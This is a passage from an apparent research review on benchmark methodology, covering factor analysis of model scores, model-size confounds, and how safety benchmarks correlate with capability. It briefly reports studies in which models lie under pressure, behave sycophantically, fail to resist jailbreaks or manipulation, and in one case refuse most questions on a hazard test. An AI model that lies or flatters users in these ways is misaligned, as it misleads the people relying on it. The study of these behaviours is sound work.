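The range of models tested also affects which abilities appear. The ADeLe Team, researchers with a rival method for describing what AI models can do, points out that an ability can't appear as a factor if every model in the panel has it or every model lacks it. Factor analysis works from differences between models, and here there are none. If every model writes grammatical English, for example, grammar will not appear as a factor, however important it is.

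The language modelling factor in Burnell and colleagues' study may partly reflect the models available at the time. Only 8 of their 29 models had gone through instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. These 8 tended to score lower on the factor, with a correlation of −0.50 between instruction tuning and factor score. All 60 models in Maimon and colleagues' panel were instruction-tuned, so their study could not compare tuned models with untuned ones.

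Panels with a wide range of model ability also make the general factor look larger, because weak models do badly on everything and strong models do well on everything. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) divided models into four periods and analysed each separately, using the same four benchmarks. The first component's share of the variance rose from 79% to 92%, then fell to 80%, and then to 64% for models released after September 2024. The fall is consistent with reasoning models pulling ahead on some tests but not others. However, each period had only three to eight models. With three models, at most two components can have any variance, so the first must explain at least half of it.

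The third reason is the choice of benchmarks, because a factor appears only if several tests share it. Burnell and colleagues used four text-prediction tests, which had loadings of 0.80 or more on the language modelling factor. If they had used only one, a factor analysis would have treated most of its peculiarities as specific to that test. Similarly, a suite without computer-use or vision tests could not have shown the Claude component.

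This is a serious limit for safety because nineteen reasoning puzzles can't reveal a separate honesty factor, even if models differ greatly in honesty. Researchers would need several honesty tests to find one, preferably in different formats so that the factor doesn't just reflect a shared format.

The ADeLe Team prefers to define abilities in advance. Its method rates how much each question requires each of 18 abilities, including reasoning, attention and knowledge of particular sciences, and then estimates how demanding a question each model can answer. The definitions don't change when new models are released. But the researchers chose the number 18, so their results can't show that models have exactly that many abilities.

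### Whether the general factor is really model size

Larger models do better on most benchmarks. Kearns argues that a factor analysis given only the scores will pick up this effect of size, which researchers may then mistake for an ability. Earlier results are consistent with this argument. In Burnell and colleagues' data, the comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. In Ilić and Gignac's data, size explained 25% of the variation in the general factor.

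To test the idea, Kearns used 4,395 models from a later version of the Open LLM Leaderboard and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of puzzles that includes detecting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects. The first step was to predict every model's score on a task from its size alone, using a scaling law, which is a curve that relates performance to scale:

expected score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−α(log n − β)))

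Here n is the number of parameters and c is the score from pure guessing. β is the log size at which a model's score is halfway between c and a perfect score, and α sets how steeply scores rise around that point. On a task with two answer choices, c is 50%, so a model whose log size equals β should score 75%. If it scores 80%, its residual is +5 points.

The second step was to correlate the residuals. If models that beat the prediction for their size on one task also tend to beat it on others, size can't be the only reason scores on different tasks correlate. The average correlation fell from 0.64 for the raw scores to 0.48 for the residuals, and the largest eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34. Parallel analysis kept five factors before the adjustment and six after it.

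Three quarters of the average correlation therefore remained after controlling for model size. Size also predicted scores on individual tasks fairly poorly, explaining between 12% and 52% of the variation. The remaining correlation could still reflect scale more broadly, because models with the same number of parameters may have been trained on very different amounts of text.

If larger models reason better because they are larger, adjusting for size would remove part of the ability that researchers wanted to measure. The adjustment shows how much of the shared variation is associated with size, but not whether that part of the variation reflects real ability.

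#### The structured capabilities model

Kearns then built size into the factor analysis. The resulting "structured capabilities model" has two layers:

capability = weight × log n + remainder

task score = sum of (loading × capability) + task-specific error

The first layer lets size influence each of five capabilities without fully determining them. The second accounts for characteristics specific to each task. Before fitting the model, Kearns transformed the scores so that the relationship between capabilities and raw scores would follow an S-shaped curve.

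The first alternative model was an ordinary linear factor analysis with no size term. Its largest factor accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared. In the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was an artifact of size.

The thesis's own comparisons make this doubtful. Kearns also fitted a version with the S-shaped curve but no size term, and its largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as in the full model. The dominant factor therefore broke up because of the curve, and adding size made hardly any difference. The new factors were also still related to size, which explained 38%, 55% and 42% of the variation in the three largest, compared with 47% for the original dominant factor. Because all three rise with size, they probably correlate with one another, so there could still be a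 general factor above them.

Adding size had mixed effects on fit. It improved AIC and BIC, two standard measures that score a model on how probable it makes the data, with a penalty for extra parameters. With the S-shaped curve, for example, AIC fell from 222,038 to 218,743 (lower is better). But measures of how closely the model reproduces the observed correlations got slightly worse. RMSEA rose from 0.062 to 0.068, although both values are acceptable.

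The second rival method was observational scaling laws, which Yangjun Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2024. It uses principal components as capabilities, so it does not account separately for error in each task. Kearns compared the two methods by leaving out one task at a time and estimating capabilities from the other 18. Kearns then used the lowest-scoring 80% of models to fit the relationship between those capabilities and the missing task, and predicted the scores of the top 20% from it.

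The average squared error was 1.156 for the structured model, 1.473 for principal components and 3.561 for predictions from size alone. The structured model did better than principal components on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference in average error was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). That test does not account for both methods being evaluated on the same tasks. Comparing them task by task gives a p-value of about 0.18, also not significant. About 70% of the structured model's total improvement over principal components came from a single task, on reasoning about the order of events. Without that task, the average errors are 0.89 for the structured model and 0.99 for principal components.

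The poor performance of size alone is more informative. If the first component were only a proxy for size, size should have predicted the missing tasks about as well as the components did, but its error was more than twice as large. The components therefore contain a good deal of information about models beyond their parameter counts.

The panel of 4,395 models is also less varied than its size suggests. Krumdick and colleagues note that most models on the leaderboard are adapted from a few base models. Parallel analysis treats each model as a separate case, so it may keep factors that reflect a few model families.

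### One ability, or many that improve together

Even a large general factor that has little to do with size could have more than one cause, and Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and improving one does not improve the others. The scores still rise together because customers want all of the abilities, so developers work on all of them.

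AI has resembled each of these worlds at different times. AlphaGo played Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned from fairly unselected web text and overtook specialized systems on many language tasks.

Psychologists have had the same argument about human intelligence. Krakauer separates the statistical fact that test scores correlate from the claim that a single mental capacity causes the correlation. Godfrey Thomson's sampling theory, from 1916, explains the correlation without such a capacity. Suppose there are 100 unrelated skills and each test draws on 60 of them at random. Two tests will have about 36 skills in common, so their scores will correlate at about 0.6. A factor analysis would find a general factor, although there is no general ability. In other theories, scores correlate because separate abilities strengthen each other as they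 develop, or because different tests use some of the same mental processes.

For AI models, Krakauer contrasts a shared mechanism, such as the network design that nearly all language models use, with shared training data and the tendency of later models to be better. Researchers may therefore also need to adjust for release date. Ilić and Gignac interpreted their results as reflecting learned material more than raw ability. According to Krakauer, they concluded that the results justified speaking of "achievement" rather than intelligence.

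Benchmark tables would look similar whether models had a single general ability or several separate ones, so running more ordinary benchmarks won't show which is true. Epoch AI suggests finding an unusual test that developers have not trained for and checking whether it correlates with the general factor. A strong correlation would be evidence for a single ability. But outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't be sure which tests are unusual. Tests on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, which could bias the sample towards low correlations.

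Haznitrama and colleagues created something close to such a test with NeuroCognition, a benchmark that adapts three tests psychologists use on people: completing patterns, searching boxes for hidden tokens, and sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning. Across ten models, the overall score correlated at 0.86 with an average of 11 standard benchmarks, which suggests a general ability. But the image version of the pattern test correlated with that average at only 0.09, which suggests a separate one. With only ten models, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, running from about 0.50 to 0.97 for the first correlation and from about −0.57 to 0.68 for the second.

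A training experiment would be more direct. A developer could take two copies of a model, train one further on accounting tasks only, and test both on chemistry, coding and translation. The extra training should help with those subjects too if one ability governs everything, but should improve only accounting if the abilities are separate. The developer would have to check that any gain did not come only from practice with a familiar answer format.

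The available evidence suggests something between the two extremes. Epoch AI treats the Claude component as a small piece of evidence for separate abilities, because Anthropic's work on agentic coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. It finds stronger evidence in developers' spending on industry-specific training material, which would be less necessary if training in one area improved all the others. But material bought for one industry might still help in other areas. Burnell and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models tended to score higher on reasoning but lower on language modelling, which is hard to explain with one ability. However, they compared different models, not the same model before and after tuning.

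### Consequences for a new test

Maimon and colleagues offer a procedure for judging whether a new benchmark is redundant. They check whether existing benchmarks predict its scores (for instance, whether it correlates above 0.90 with one of them), how well the existing factors reproduce its scores, and whether adding it changes those factors. They average the results into a number from −1 (redundant) to 1 (novel). By this measure, HellaSwag and two sentiment tests were redundant, and TruthfulQA and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, were novel.

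Like any check for low correlation, the procedure can't tell a new ability from noise. A test can also add information to a suite and still measure something that everyone would call capability, as GPQA's place at the novel end shows. The same goes for the image puzzles in NeuroCognition. Even if their correlation with the general average really is close to zero, solving them is a skill, and a model that got better at it would be more capable. A low correlation with the general factor is therefore not enough to show that a new safety test doesn't measure capability.

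The two explanations also affect how to read a high correlation. Suppose a new honesty test correlates at 0.9 with the capability score. If a single ability governs everything, the test probably measures that ability, and the correlation should hold for future models. If developers have been improving many separate things at once, honesty may be one of them, and the correlation would last only while developers kept working on both honesty and capability. If a company stopped training for honesty, its next model could be more capable but less honest, and anyone who had dropped the test as redundant would not detect the change.

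## Correlating safety benchmarks with capability

Once every model in a panel has a capability score, researchers can check a safety benchmark by running the same models on it and seeing whether they rank in the same order. Ren and colleagues did this in 2024 for dozens of safety benchmarks. They wanted to know which ones could be used for safetywashing, their name for presenting a gain in general capability as progress on safety.

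### The procedure

Ren and colleagues started from the capability scores described earlier, which they computed from 12 benchmarks, separately for 26 chat models and 27 base models. They then adjusted the safety scores so that higher always meant safer. Tests of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals) usually report the share of attacks that succeed, so the researchers used the share that fail. They also inverted scores on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone build biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks, so that a model with more wrong answers counted as safer.

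The next step was to compute each test's capability correlation. More capable models look safer on a test if its correlation is positive and less safe if it is negative.

Ren and colleagues also correlated each safety score with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training the model. Where developers had not published a figure, they estimated it as

compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

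where tokens are the word fragments that a model reads. A model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens comes to about 8.4 × 10²² operations. They had figures for 21 of the 26 chat models. The compute correlation doesn't depend on which 12 benchmarks went into the capability score, so it guards against an odd choice of benchmarks. It is not very independent evidence, though. Among the base models, compute and the capability score correlated at 0.965.

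How high is high? For comparison, Ren and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.815 between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams that test much the same thing. Their capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.675 on average across the chat models. They call a correlation below 0.40 low. (They print correlations as percentages, so 0.815 appears as 81.5%.)

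The 0.675 figure is a somewhat unfair comparison because it describes pairs of single benchmarks, whereas a safety test is compared with a score built from 12. Correlations with the combined score tend to be higher because it is less noisy than any single benchmark, and those of the 12 benchmarks are raised further because each contributes to the score. The 12 correlated with the capability score at 0.83 on average, but they varied widely, and MATH, a set of competition math problems, reached only 0.62. A safety test at 0.8 therefore correlates with capability about as strongly as a typical capability benchmark does, and one at 0.6 about as strongly as MATH.

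### Results

The table gives the main results. The compute column is for chat models, and a dash means that there is no comparable figure.

| Test | What it asks of a model | Capability, chat models | Capability, base models | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions about long passages | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| ANLI | Inferences chosen to fool earlier models | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
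| TruthfulQA | Avoiding popular misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| MT-Bench | Conversations that another model grades | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| AdvGLUE | Language tasks with typos and altered wording | 0.66 | – | 0.69 |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against other models | 0.62 | – | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.34 |
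| CrowS-Pairs | Not favouring stereotyped sentences | 0.29 | −0.32 | 0.03 |
| GCG | Resisting computer-generated jailbreak text | −0.28 | −0.62 | −0.09 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting jailbreaks that people wrote | −0.31 | −0.79 | −0.15 |
| BBQ, ambiguous | Not guessing from stereotypes | −0.37 | 0.31 | −0.18 |
| TAP | Resisting jailbreaks that another model wrote | −0.43 | −0.79 | −0.23 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −0.50 | −0.48 | −0.32 |
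| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 | −0.66 | −0.67 |
| WMDP, chemical | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −0.81 | −0.91 | −0.83 |
| WMDP, cyber | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −0.86 | −0.88 | −0.86 |
| WMDP, biological | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −0.88 | −0.93 | −0.91 |

Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined are closely tied to capability. The tie is easy to believe for MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, which researchers have used to measure alignment with human preferences. People prefer competent answers, so a smarter model wins more votes.

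GPQA and QuALITY are a less convincing case. Researchers have used them to study scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. GPQA's questions were meant to be hard enough for realistic experiments on how people could get truthful answers from such a system. Such experiments measure how well the supervision works, and the model's own accuracy on the questions is only part of the setting. The high correlations show that accuracy on GPQA measures capability, which few people would dispute. They don't show that an oversight method tested on GPQA is capability research. Ren and colleagues object that existing evaluations in the field fail to separate oversight from capability, and that much of the work ends up as better question answering.

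Small differences in a benchmark's design can greatly change its correlation with capability. The ambiguous questions in BBQ, a bias benchmark, leave out the information needed to answer, and scores on them correlated with capability at −0.37. Other BBQ questions supply that information, and scores on those correlated at 0.77, because careful reading is enough to answer them. BBQ includes the second set as a foil for the first, but Google DeepMind reported the score on it as a safety result for its Gemma models.

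Tests of adversarial robustness, which measure how well a model performs on inputs chosen to make it fail, also differ in how they correlate with capability. Adding typos and paraphrases to ordinary language tasks hardly changed their correlation with capability (0.66 with the changes, 0.62 without). Jailbreak tests had negative correlations. In image recognition, scores on naturally confusing photographs had a correlation of 0.98 with ordinary accuracy, while scores under an attack that computes tiny changes to the pixels had a correlation of −0.42.

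Ren and colleagues emphasize this split. For several research areas, they list verbal arguments on both sides before giving the results. On robustness, one side argues that a truly intelligent system would not fall for trivial tricks, and the other that people are intelligent and still see optical illusions. Both arguments apply about equally well to typos and to jailbreaks, so nobody could have used either one to predict that the two would differ. Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark measure and report its correlation with capability.

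### Knowing what is right and tending to do it

ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI both concern morality, but ETHICS has a correlation of 0.82 with general capability, while MACHIAVELLI has a correlation of −0.50. Ren and colleagues suggest this may be because ETHICS tests whether a model can recognize what is right, which is a kind of knowledge, while MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure propensities, meaning what a model tends to do. A model that knows more should do better on tests of knowledge, but it won't necessarily behave better.

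They offer this only tentatively and say that nobody should rely on such a distinction without measuring. Their rule is based on three benchmarks and can't explain the spread in their own data on ETHICS. All five parts of ETHICS are about moral judgement, but their correlations with capability across the chat models ranged from 0.39 for duties to 0.75 for comparing how pleasant two situations are.

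Later work on honesty fits this distinction. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) first ask a model a factual question neutrally to find out what it believes. They then pressure it to say something else, for instance by asking for a press statement, and count a lie when it contradicts its earlier answer. Across 27 models, training compute correlated at 0.87 with the accuracy of the models' beliefs and at −0.60 with honesty. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) also found that larger open models tended to be more accurate but not consistently more honest. For example, Llama-3.1-8B was more accurate than Qwen-2.5-7B (64% against 50%) but less honest (56% against 60%).

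*BrokenMath* (2025), which measures sycophancy by asking models to prove false theorems, provides a counterexample. Across eleven models, those that were better at mathematics were less likely to go along with the false claim, and the correlation between skill and sycophancy was −0.68. If sycophancy is rescored so that higher means safer, the correlation becomes 0.68, compared with Ren and colleagues' −0.67. Going along with a user is a propensity, but a model can resist a false theorem only if it notices that the theorem is false. A test of behaviour will therefore track capability whenever good behaviour depends on noticing something that is difficult to spot.

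### Measurements on newer models

All the language models in *Safetywashing* date from 2024 or earlier. They include Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 1.5, and none of them reasons at length before answering. All are open models, because many of the tests needed the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible answer, which are often unavailable for closed models. The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable than any of these.

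Desai and colleagues ran the broadest later check, using 53 models, half of them released in October 2024 or later. They tested whether benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlate more strongly with capability benchmarks than with benchmarks of other safety concepts. The average absolute correlation with capability was higher by 0.04 overall, by 0.04 among the older models and by 0.06 among the newer ones. These gaps are small, but the safety benchmarks should have correlated more strongly with each other than with capability, and they didn't in either group. Privacy still had a strong negative correlation with capability, as did unsafe behaviour, a category that includes WMDP and a sycophancy test.

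Desai and colleagues also tried to predict individual answers. For each pair of benchmarks, they gave every model either one shared ability or a separate ability for each benchmark. They compared the predictions by AUC, the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen correct answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. Separate abilities raised AUC by 0.012 both for pairs of one ethics and one capability benchmark and for pairs of two capability benchmarks. They raised it by 0.062 for a refusal benchmark paired with an over-refusal benchmark. By this measure, ethics benchmarks were about as close to capability benchmarks as capability benchmarks were to each other.

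Other recent studies cover one property each, and their results vary. *CAVEAT* (2026) tests agents in an online shop designed to steer them away from the best purchase. With little reasoning, every version of GPT-5 chose the best product 0% of the time, compared with 11.7% for GPT-5.5 and 51.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With more reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 90%. Among these OpenAI models, robustness clearly rises with capability.

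*AgentPerturb* (2026) found a much weaker relationship. It measures the share of its normal score that an agent loses when something disturbs its interactions. More capable models tended to lose less on both of its benchmarks, but neither result was significant. With only ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, so a moderate correlation remains possible. Two DeepSeek models one point apart on the capability index differed more than tenfold in their loss on one benchmark. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) also found only a weak, non-significant tendency for models with higher GPQA scores to resist instructions hidden in the material they read.

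Sycophancy may no longer be getting worse. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested 102 models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1, by checking whether they gave more reasons for or against what a user was already inclined to do. Every model gave more reasons in favour, but newer models did not tend to be more sycophantic. Release date is only a rough stand-in for capability, and the test differs from the one in *Safetywashing*. Still, if the old correlation of −0.67 held for this kind of sycophancy, newer models should have been visibly worse.

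### Whether the correlation comes from the test or from the developers

Critics of the method point out that a capability correlation depends on which models developers happened to build. More capable models tend to be newer, and developers may have put more safety work into them. A test could then correlate strongly with capability even if capability does not affect the property it measures. Conversely, if developers started removing hazardous knowledge from their most capable models, the correlation for WMDP would move towards zero or become positive, even with the same questions.

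The jailbreak results in *Safetywashing* support this objection. The correlation for human-written jailbreaks was −0.79 among base models and −0.31 among chat models, and the other two attacks showed a similar difference. Base models have not been trained to refuse, so their results probably depend mostly on whether they can produce the harmful answer. Chat models have been, but the amount of training varies by developer. Ren and colleagues say that their results generally do not change markedly between the two groups, which is true of sycophancy and WMDP but not of jailbreaks.

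A newer example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which refused to answer 666 of 1,000 WMDP questions in Desai and colleagues' tests. The scoring counted refusals as wrong answers, so the model's accuracy could be at most 33%, while guessing among four options gives 25%. A very capable model therefore appears to have very little knowledge of the subject because of a decision by its developer.

*DeepSight* (2026) reports how well models resist being induced to manipulate people. Resistance scores were around 30% to 33% for models from 2024 and early 2025, fell to mostly 1% to 5% for those from later in 2025, and partly recovered that December. The researchers suggest that leading laboratories may have brought back specific safety measures. Capability rose throughout the period, so it can't explain both the fall and the recovery.

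Ren and colleagues accept part of this point. They describe safety properties as a list of requirements that changes over time, and recommend remeasuring the correlations whenever developers adopt new training techniques. Someone deciding what to work on may also not need to know why a property has been improving. If ordinary development has improved it for years, it may well continue to, at least while developers' priorities stay the same.

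### What noise does to a correlation

A low correlation can also come from an unreliable test. Measurement reliability is how consistent a test's scores are when researchers repeat it, not how reliably an AI agent performs its tasks. A reliability of 0.9 means that 90% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between models and 10% is noise.

Noise in one test is unrelated to noise in another, so on average it adds nothing to the top of Pearson's formula, the sum of products. It does make both sets of scores more spread out, which increases the bottom. The result is a formula that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904:

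observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

Suppose a safety property has a true correlation of 0.8 with capability. The capability score combines many benchmarks and has a reliability of 0.9, but the safety test has a reliability of only 0.25, so most of the variation in models' safety scores is noise. The observed correlation will be 0.8 × √(0.9 × 0.25), or 0.38. This is low by Ren and colleagues' standard, so the test will seem to measure something other than capability, even though most of the variation that isn't noise tracks capability.

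Researchers can reverse the calculation if they know the reliabilities, which they can estimate by running each test twice. Discrim-Eval had an observed correlation of 0.33. If its reliability were 0.5, the corrected figure would be about 0.5, which is no longer low. The formula is exact for Pearson correlations but only approximate for rank correlations. The corrected figure is also less certain than the observed one, especially when either test's reliability is very low.

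Safety tests have several sources of noise that a mathematics test with fixed answers lacks. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) cites evidence that results can change substantially with the order of responses, the wording of the grading prompt, the choice of grading model, and the style of an answer. In its own comparison of five harm benchmarks on 13 open models, the safest and least safe models kept their ranks across set-ups, but the ranks of fine-tuned models changed considerably.

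Averages over many benchmarks are steadier. When Desai and colleagues replaced one grading model with another on four benchmarks, none of their main statistics changed by more than 0.06. A test on which models score nearly the same also has low reliability, because even a little noise makes up a large share of the variation in scores. MACHIAVELLI may have this problem, since its scores varied little between models.

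The correlations are also imprecise because the panel has only 26 models. An observed correlation of 0.40 is compatible with a true correlation between about 0 and 0.7. For TruthfulQA's 0.81, the range is about 0.6 to 0.9.

This objection weakens only the near-zero correlations in *Safetywashing*, such as those for bias. Noise pulls correlations towards zero, so the true figures for ETHICS and TruthfulQA are probably higher than the published ones. Noise also doesn't turn a positive correlation into a strong negative one, so it can't explain the results for sycophancy or WMDP. Developers who want to report a low capability correlation for a new benchmark should also report the benchmark's reliability.

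### Strong negative correlations

Ren and colleagues describe WMDP as generally not prone to safetywashing, yet its correlations with capability are among the strongest in the table. Like the invented Test Q, it ranks models in nearly the reverse order of capability, so its ranking adds little information.

*Safetywashing* describes the correlations for MACHIAVELLI (−0.50) and the jailbreak tests (one of which is at −0.43) as "low", although both figures are further from zero than 0.40. This wording hides the fact that these tests are correlated with capability. Of the 19 rows in the table, eight have a chat-model correlation above 0.40, six have one below −0.40, and only five lie in between. Judged on whether they are distinct from capability, most of these tests therefore do badly, including several that *Safetywashing* treats as satisfactory.

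However, Ren and colleagues were mainly asking whether a developer could raise a safety score just by training a bigger model. On WMDP, that would lower the score. To raise it, the developer has to suppress hazardous knowledge, for example through unlearning, which is training that aims to remove particular knowledge from a model. WMDP is therefore a sensible target for safety research, even though it is nearly a capability test with its sign reversed. It is also useful as a warning, because a government that wants to know whether a model could help someone make a pathogen needs the answer for that model, even if other tests predict it well.

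A negative correlation with capability does not support the claim that WMDP measures a separate safety trait. If two models score differently on WMDP and neither has had unlearning or refusal training, the most likely explanation is that one has more general knowledge.

### The case for problems that scale does not solve

As the drug dose example showed, a property can track capability and still matter for safety. Ren and colleagues' argument is about where safety researchers should focus, and it draws on "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton. Sutton observed that methods that make the most of a fixed amount of computing power keep losing to methods that can use more, because computing power keeps growing.

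Developers will keep making models more capable because they have strong commercial reasons to. A safety property that improves with capability will therefore improve even if no safety researcher works on it. There are few safety researchers, so they should choose problems that will remain or get worse as models become more capable. Ren and colleagues call success on these problems "differential" progress, meaning that safety improves more than it would have through capability gains alone.

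This argument implies that the best new training method would make a safety property improve with capability from then on. A high correlation can therefore be a sign that past safety work succeeded. For example, if developers widely adopted a technique that made larger models harder to jailbreak, jailbreak test scores would become more correlated with capability, and researchers could move on to other problems.

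The weakest step is assuming that correlations will last, and TruthfulQA is the clearest example of one that didn't. Early research found that larger models did worse on it because they had picked up more misconceptions from their training text, but the trend later reversed. *Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) reports the correlation between TruthfulQA and HellaSwag, the common-sense benchmark. It was −0.99 across the eight Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and above 0.78 among Llama, Falcon and OPT models with more than 7 billion parameters. The comparison is imperfect because the first figure comes from a single family and the second from several. But a researcher who had measured only small models would have concluded that scale makes models less truthful. Sycophancy could also get worse with scale and then improve, while some other properties could improve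 first and then get worse.

A correlation also doesn't show whether the scores are good enough. A safety property could rise steadily with capability and still be far too low when developers release the model. In *CAVEAT*, the best result was 90%, so the agent still failed to make the best purchase one time in ten. An error rate that is acceptable in a chatbot may be unacceptable in an agent with access to a bank account, and more capable models tend to get more access. Ren and colleagues make the related point that even if truthfulness improves with capability, the potential for misuse also increases, so overall risk may not fall.

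A benchmark may also capture only the part of a property that improves with scale. A model could become better at everyday moral questions while remaining just as likely to mislead people in rare, high-stakes situations. Ren and colleagues agree that this could happen, and conclude that current benchmarks fail to capture what matters. That seems right, but it means that the 0.82 correlation for ETHICS is a much weaker reason to withhold funding from work on machine ethics than from work aimed at raising the ETHICS score.

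### What a low correlation leaves open

Ren and colleagues say that a low correlation with capability doesn't indicate a benchmark's quality, and they repeat the warning when they discuss the bias tests. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) measured the correlations among nine of the benchmarks that *Safetywashing* had found less prone to tracking capability. The three jailbreak tests clearly correlated with each other. Many of the other pairs had very low correlations, even though three of the nine were bias tests.

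If these tests all measured a single property called safety, their scores should still correlate at least moderately after controlling for capability. There may be no such property, since a model could easily resist jailbreaks but be racially biased, or the reverse. Weak correlations could also come from noise or from tests that measure something irrelevant.

A capability correlation also doesn't detect faults in how a benchmark computes its score. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined R-Judge, a test of whether a model can recognize unsafe behaviour in records of what agents did. A program that always answers "unsafe" would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models tested, even though all five could distinguish safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. Finding this fault required calculating the score of a useless strategy.

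### Comparing methods on a single model

A test that tracks capability across models can still be useful for comparing safety methods on one model. Suppose a model scores 60 on TruthfulQA, then 66 after one kind of extra training or 61 after another. Both versions started from the same model, so differences in size or original training can't explain the gap. If scores on capability benchmarks stay the same, the first method has probably changed how the model handles misconceptions in particular.

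The capability check is necessary because the extra training could itself make the model more capable. Teaching the model thousands of new facts might also raise its TruthfulQA score to 66. Repeating the comparison on models of several sizes would show whether the method becomes more or less effective with scale, which is Ren and colleagues' other criterion for judging a safety technique.

They accept that such comparisons can be sound, but doubt that researchers and companies will keep using them. They cite image recognition, where early work on whether models could recognize blurred or distorted pictures used measures that took account of a model's ordinary accuracy. Later researchers increasingly used measures that didn't, and bigger models then appeared more robust. They argue that once a safety score becomes popular, there is strong pressure to raise it by any means that works, and improving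 capability is often the easiest. The use of BBQ's foil questions as a safety result shows how little control a benchmark's creators have over how others use it.

However, Ren and colleagues note that holding the model constant is still common in research on out-of-distribution detection, the task of detecting inputs unlike anything in the training data. Researchers who compare methods in academic papers may follow this rule because reviewers can insist on it. A company announcing a new model has no earlier version with the same capability to compare it with, and nobody can make it look for one. Ren and colleagues would therefore prefer benchmarks designed to exclude capability from the score, such as calibration error rather than the Brier score. Both are used to judge how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

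## Measuring what a safety score adds once capability is removed

A safety score that correlates at 0.8 with capability shares 64% of its variance with it (0.8 squared). The other 36% could be noise or the information a buyer most wants. Suppose a bank is choosing between two equally capable models, and an honesty test puts them ten points apart. The bank can't tell from the test's correlation with capability whether those ten points matter. To find out, researchers need to compare the models' outcomes, such as how often each one leaks customers' data, after adjusting for differences in capability.

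### Partial correlation

Partial correlation measures how closely a safety score tracks an outcome after accounting for capability. One straight line is fitted to predict the safety score from capability, and another to predict the outcome from capability. Each AI model then has two residuals, which are the differences between its actual and predicted safety score and between its actual and predicted outcome. The partial correlation is the correlation between these two sets of residuals. If it is positive, models that score as safer than their capability predicts also tend to have better outcomes than it predicts. *Safety, or Just Capability?* applied this method to ranks and detected no remaining link between three agent-safety scores and success at customer-service tasks.

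The three ordinary correlations are enough to calculate it. With S for the safety score, C for capability and Y for the outcome,

partial correlation = (r_SY − r_SC × r_CY) / √((1 − r_SC²)(1 − r_CY²))

The product r_SC × r_CY is the correlation we would expect between safety and the outcome if capability were the only link between them. Suppose safety correlates with the outcome at 0.5 and capability does at 0.6. If safety and capability correlate at 0.8, the expected correlation is 0.48, and the partial correlation is 0.02/0.48, or 0.04. If safety and capability correlate at only 0.2, the expected correlation is 0.12, and the partial correlation is 0.38/0.78, or 0.48.

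Regression expresses the same result as a gain in explained variance. Capability alone explains 0.6², or 36%, of the variation in the outcome. Adding the safety score raises this by

gain = (partial correlation)² × (1 − r_CY²)

The gain is 0.1 percentage points in the first case and 15 points in the second. The table adds two cases in which safety and capability still correlate at 0.8.

| Safety with outcome | Capability with outcome | Safety with capability | Partial correlation | Gain in explained variance |
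|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.1 points |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.48 | 15.0 points |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.46 | 13.4 points |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.38 | 9.0 points |

The third test is as closely tied to capability as the first, but it adds almost as much explained variance as the second. A rule that rejected tests with a capability correlation of 0.8 would have excluded it. In the last row, higher safety scores go with better outcomes across the whole panel, but with worse outcomes among equally capable models. The gain in explained variance is always positive, so it doesn't show this reversal. Researchers should also report the sign of the partial correlation.

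Ren and colleagues' chat panel has 26 models. With a panel of that size, the 95% confidence interval for a partial correlation of 0.48 runs from about 0.10 to 0.74. The interval for a partial correlation of 0.04 runs from about −0.36 to 0.43, so a panel of that size can't show that a safety score adds nothing beyond capability.

### Error in the capability score

These calculations assume the capability score measures capability perfectly. Suppose a safety score is related to the outcome only through capability. If the safety score correlates at 0.8 with true capability, and true capability correlates at 0.6 with the outcome, then the safety score correlates at 0.48 with the outcome. With perfect measurement, the partial correlation between the safety score and the outcome, controlling for capability, is zero.

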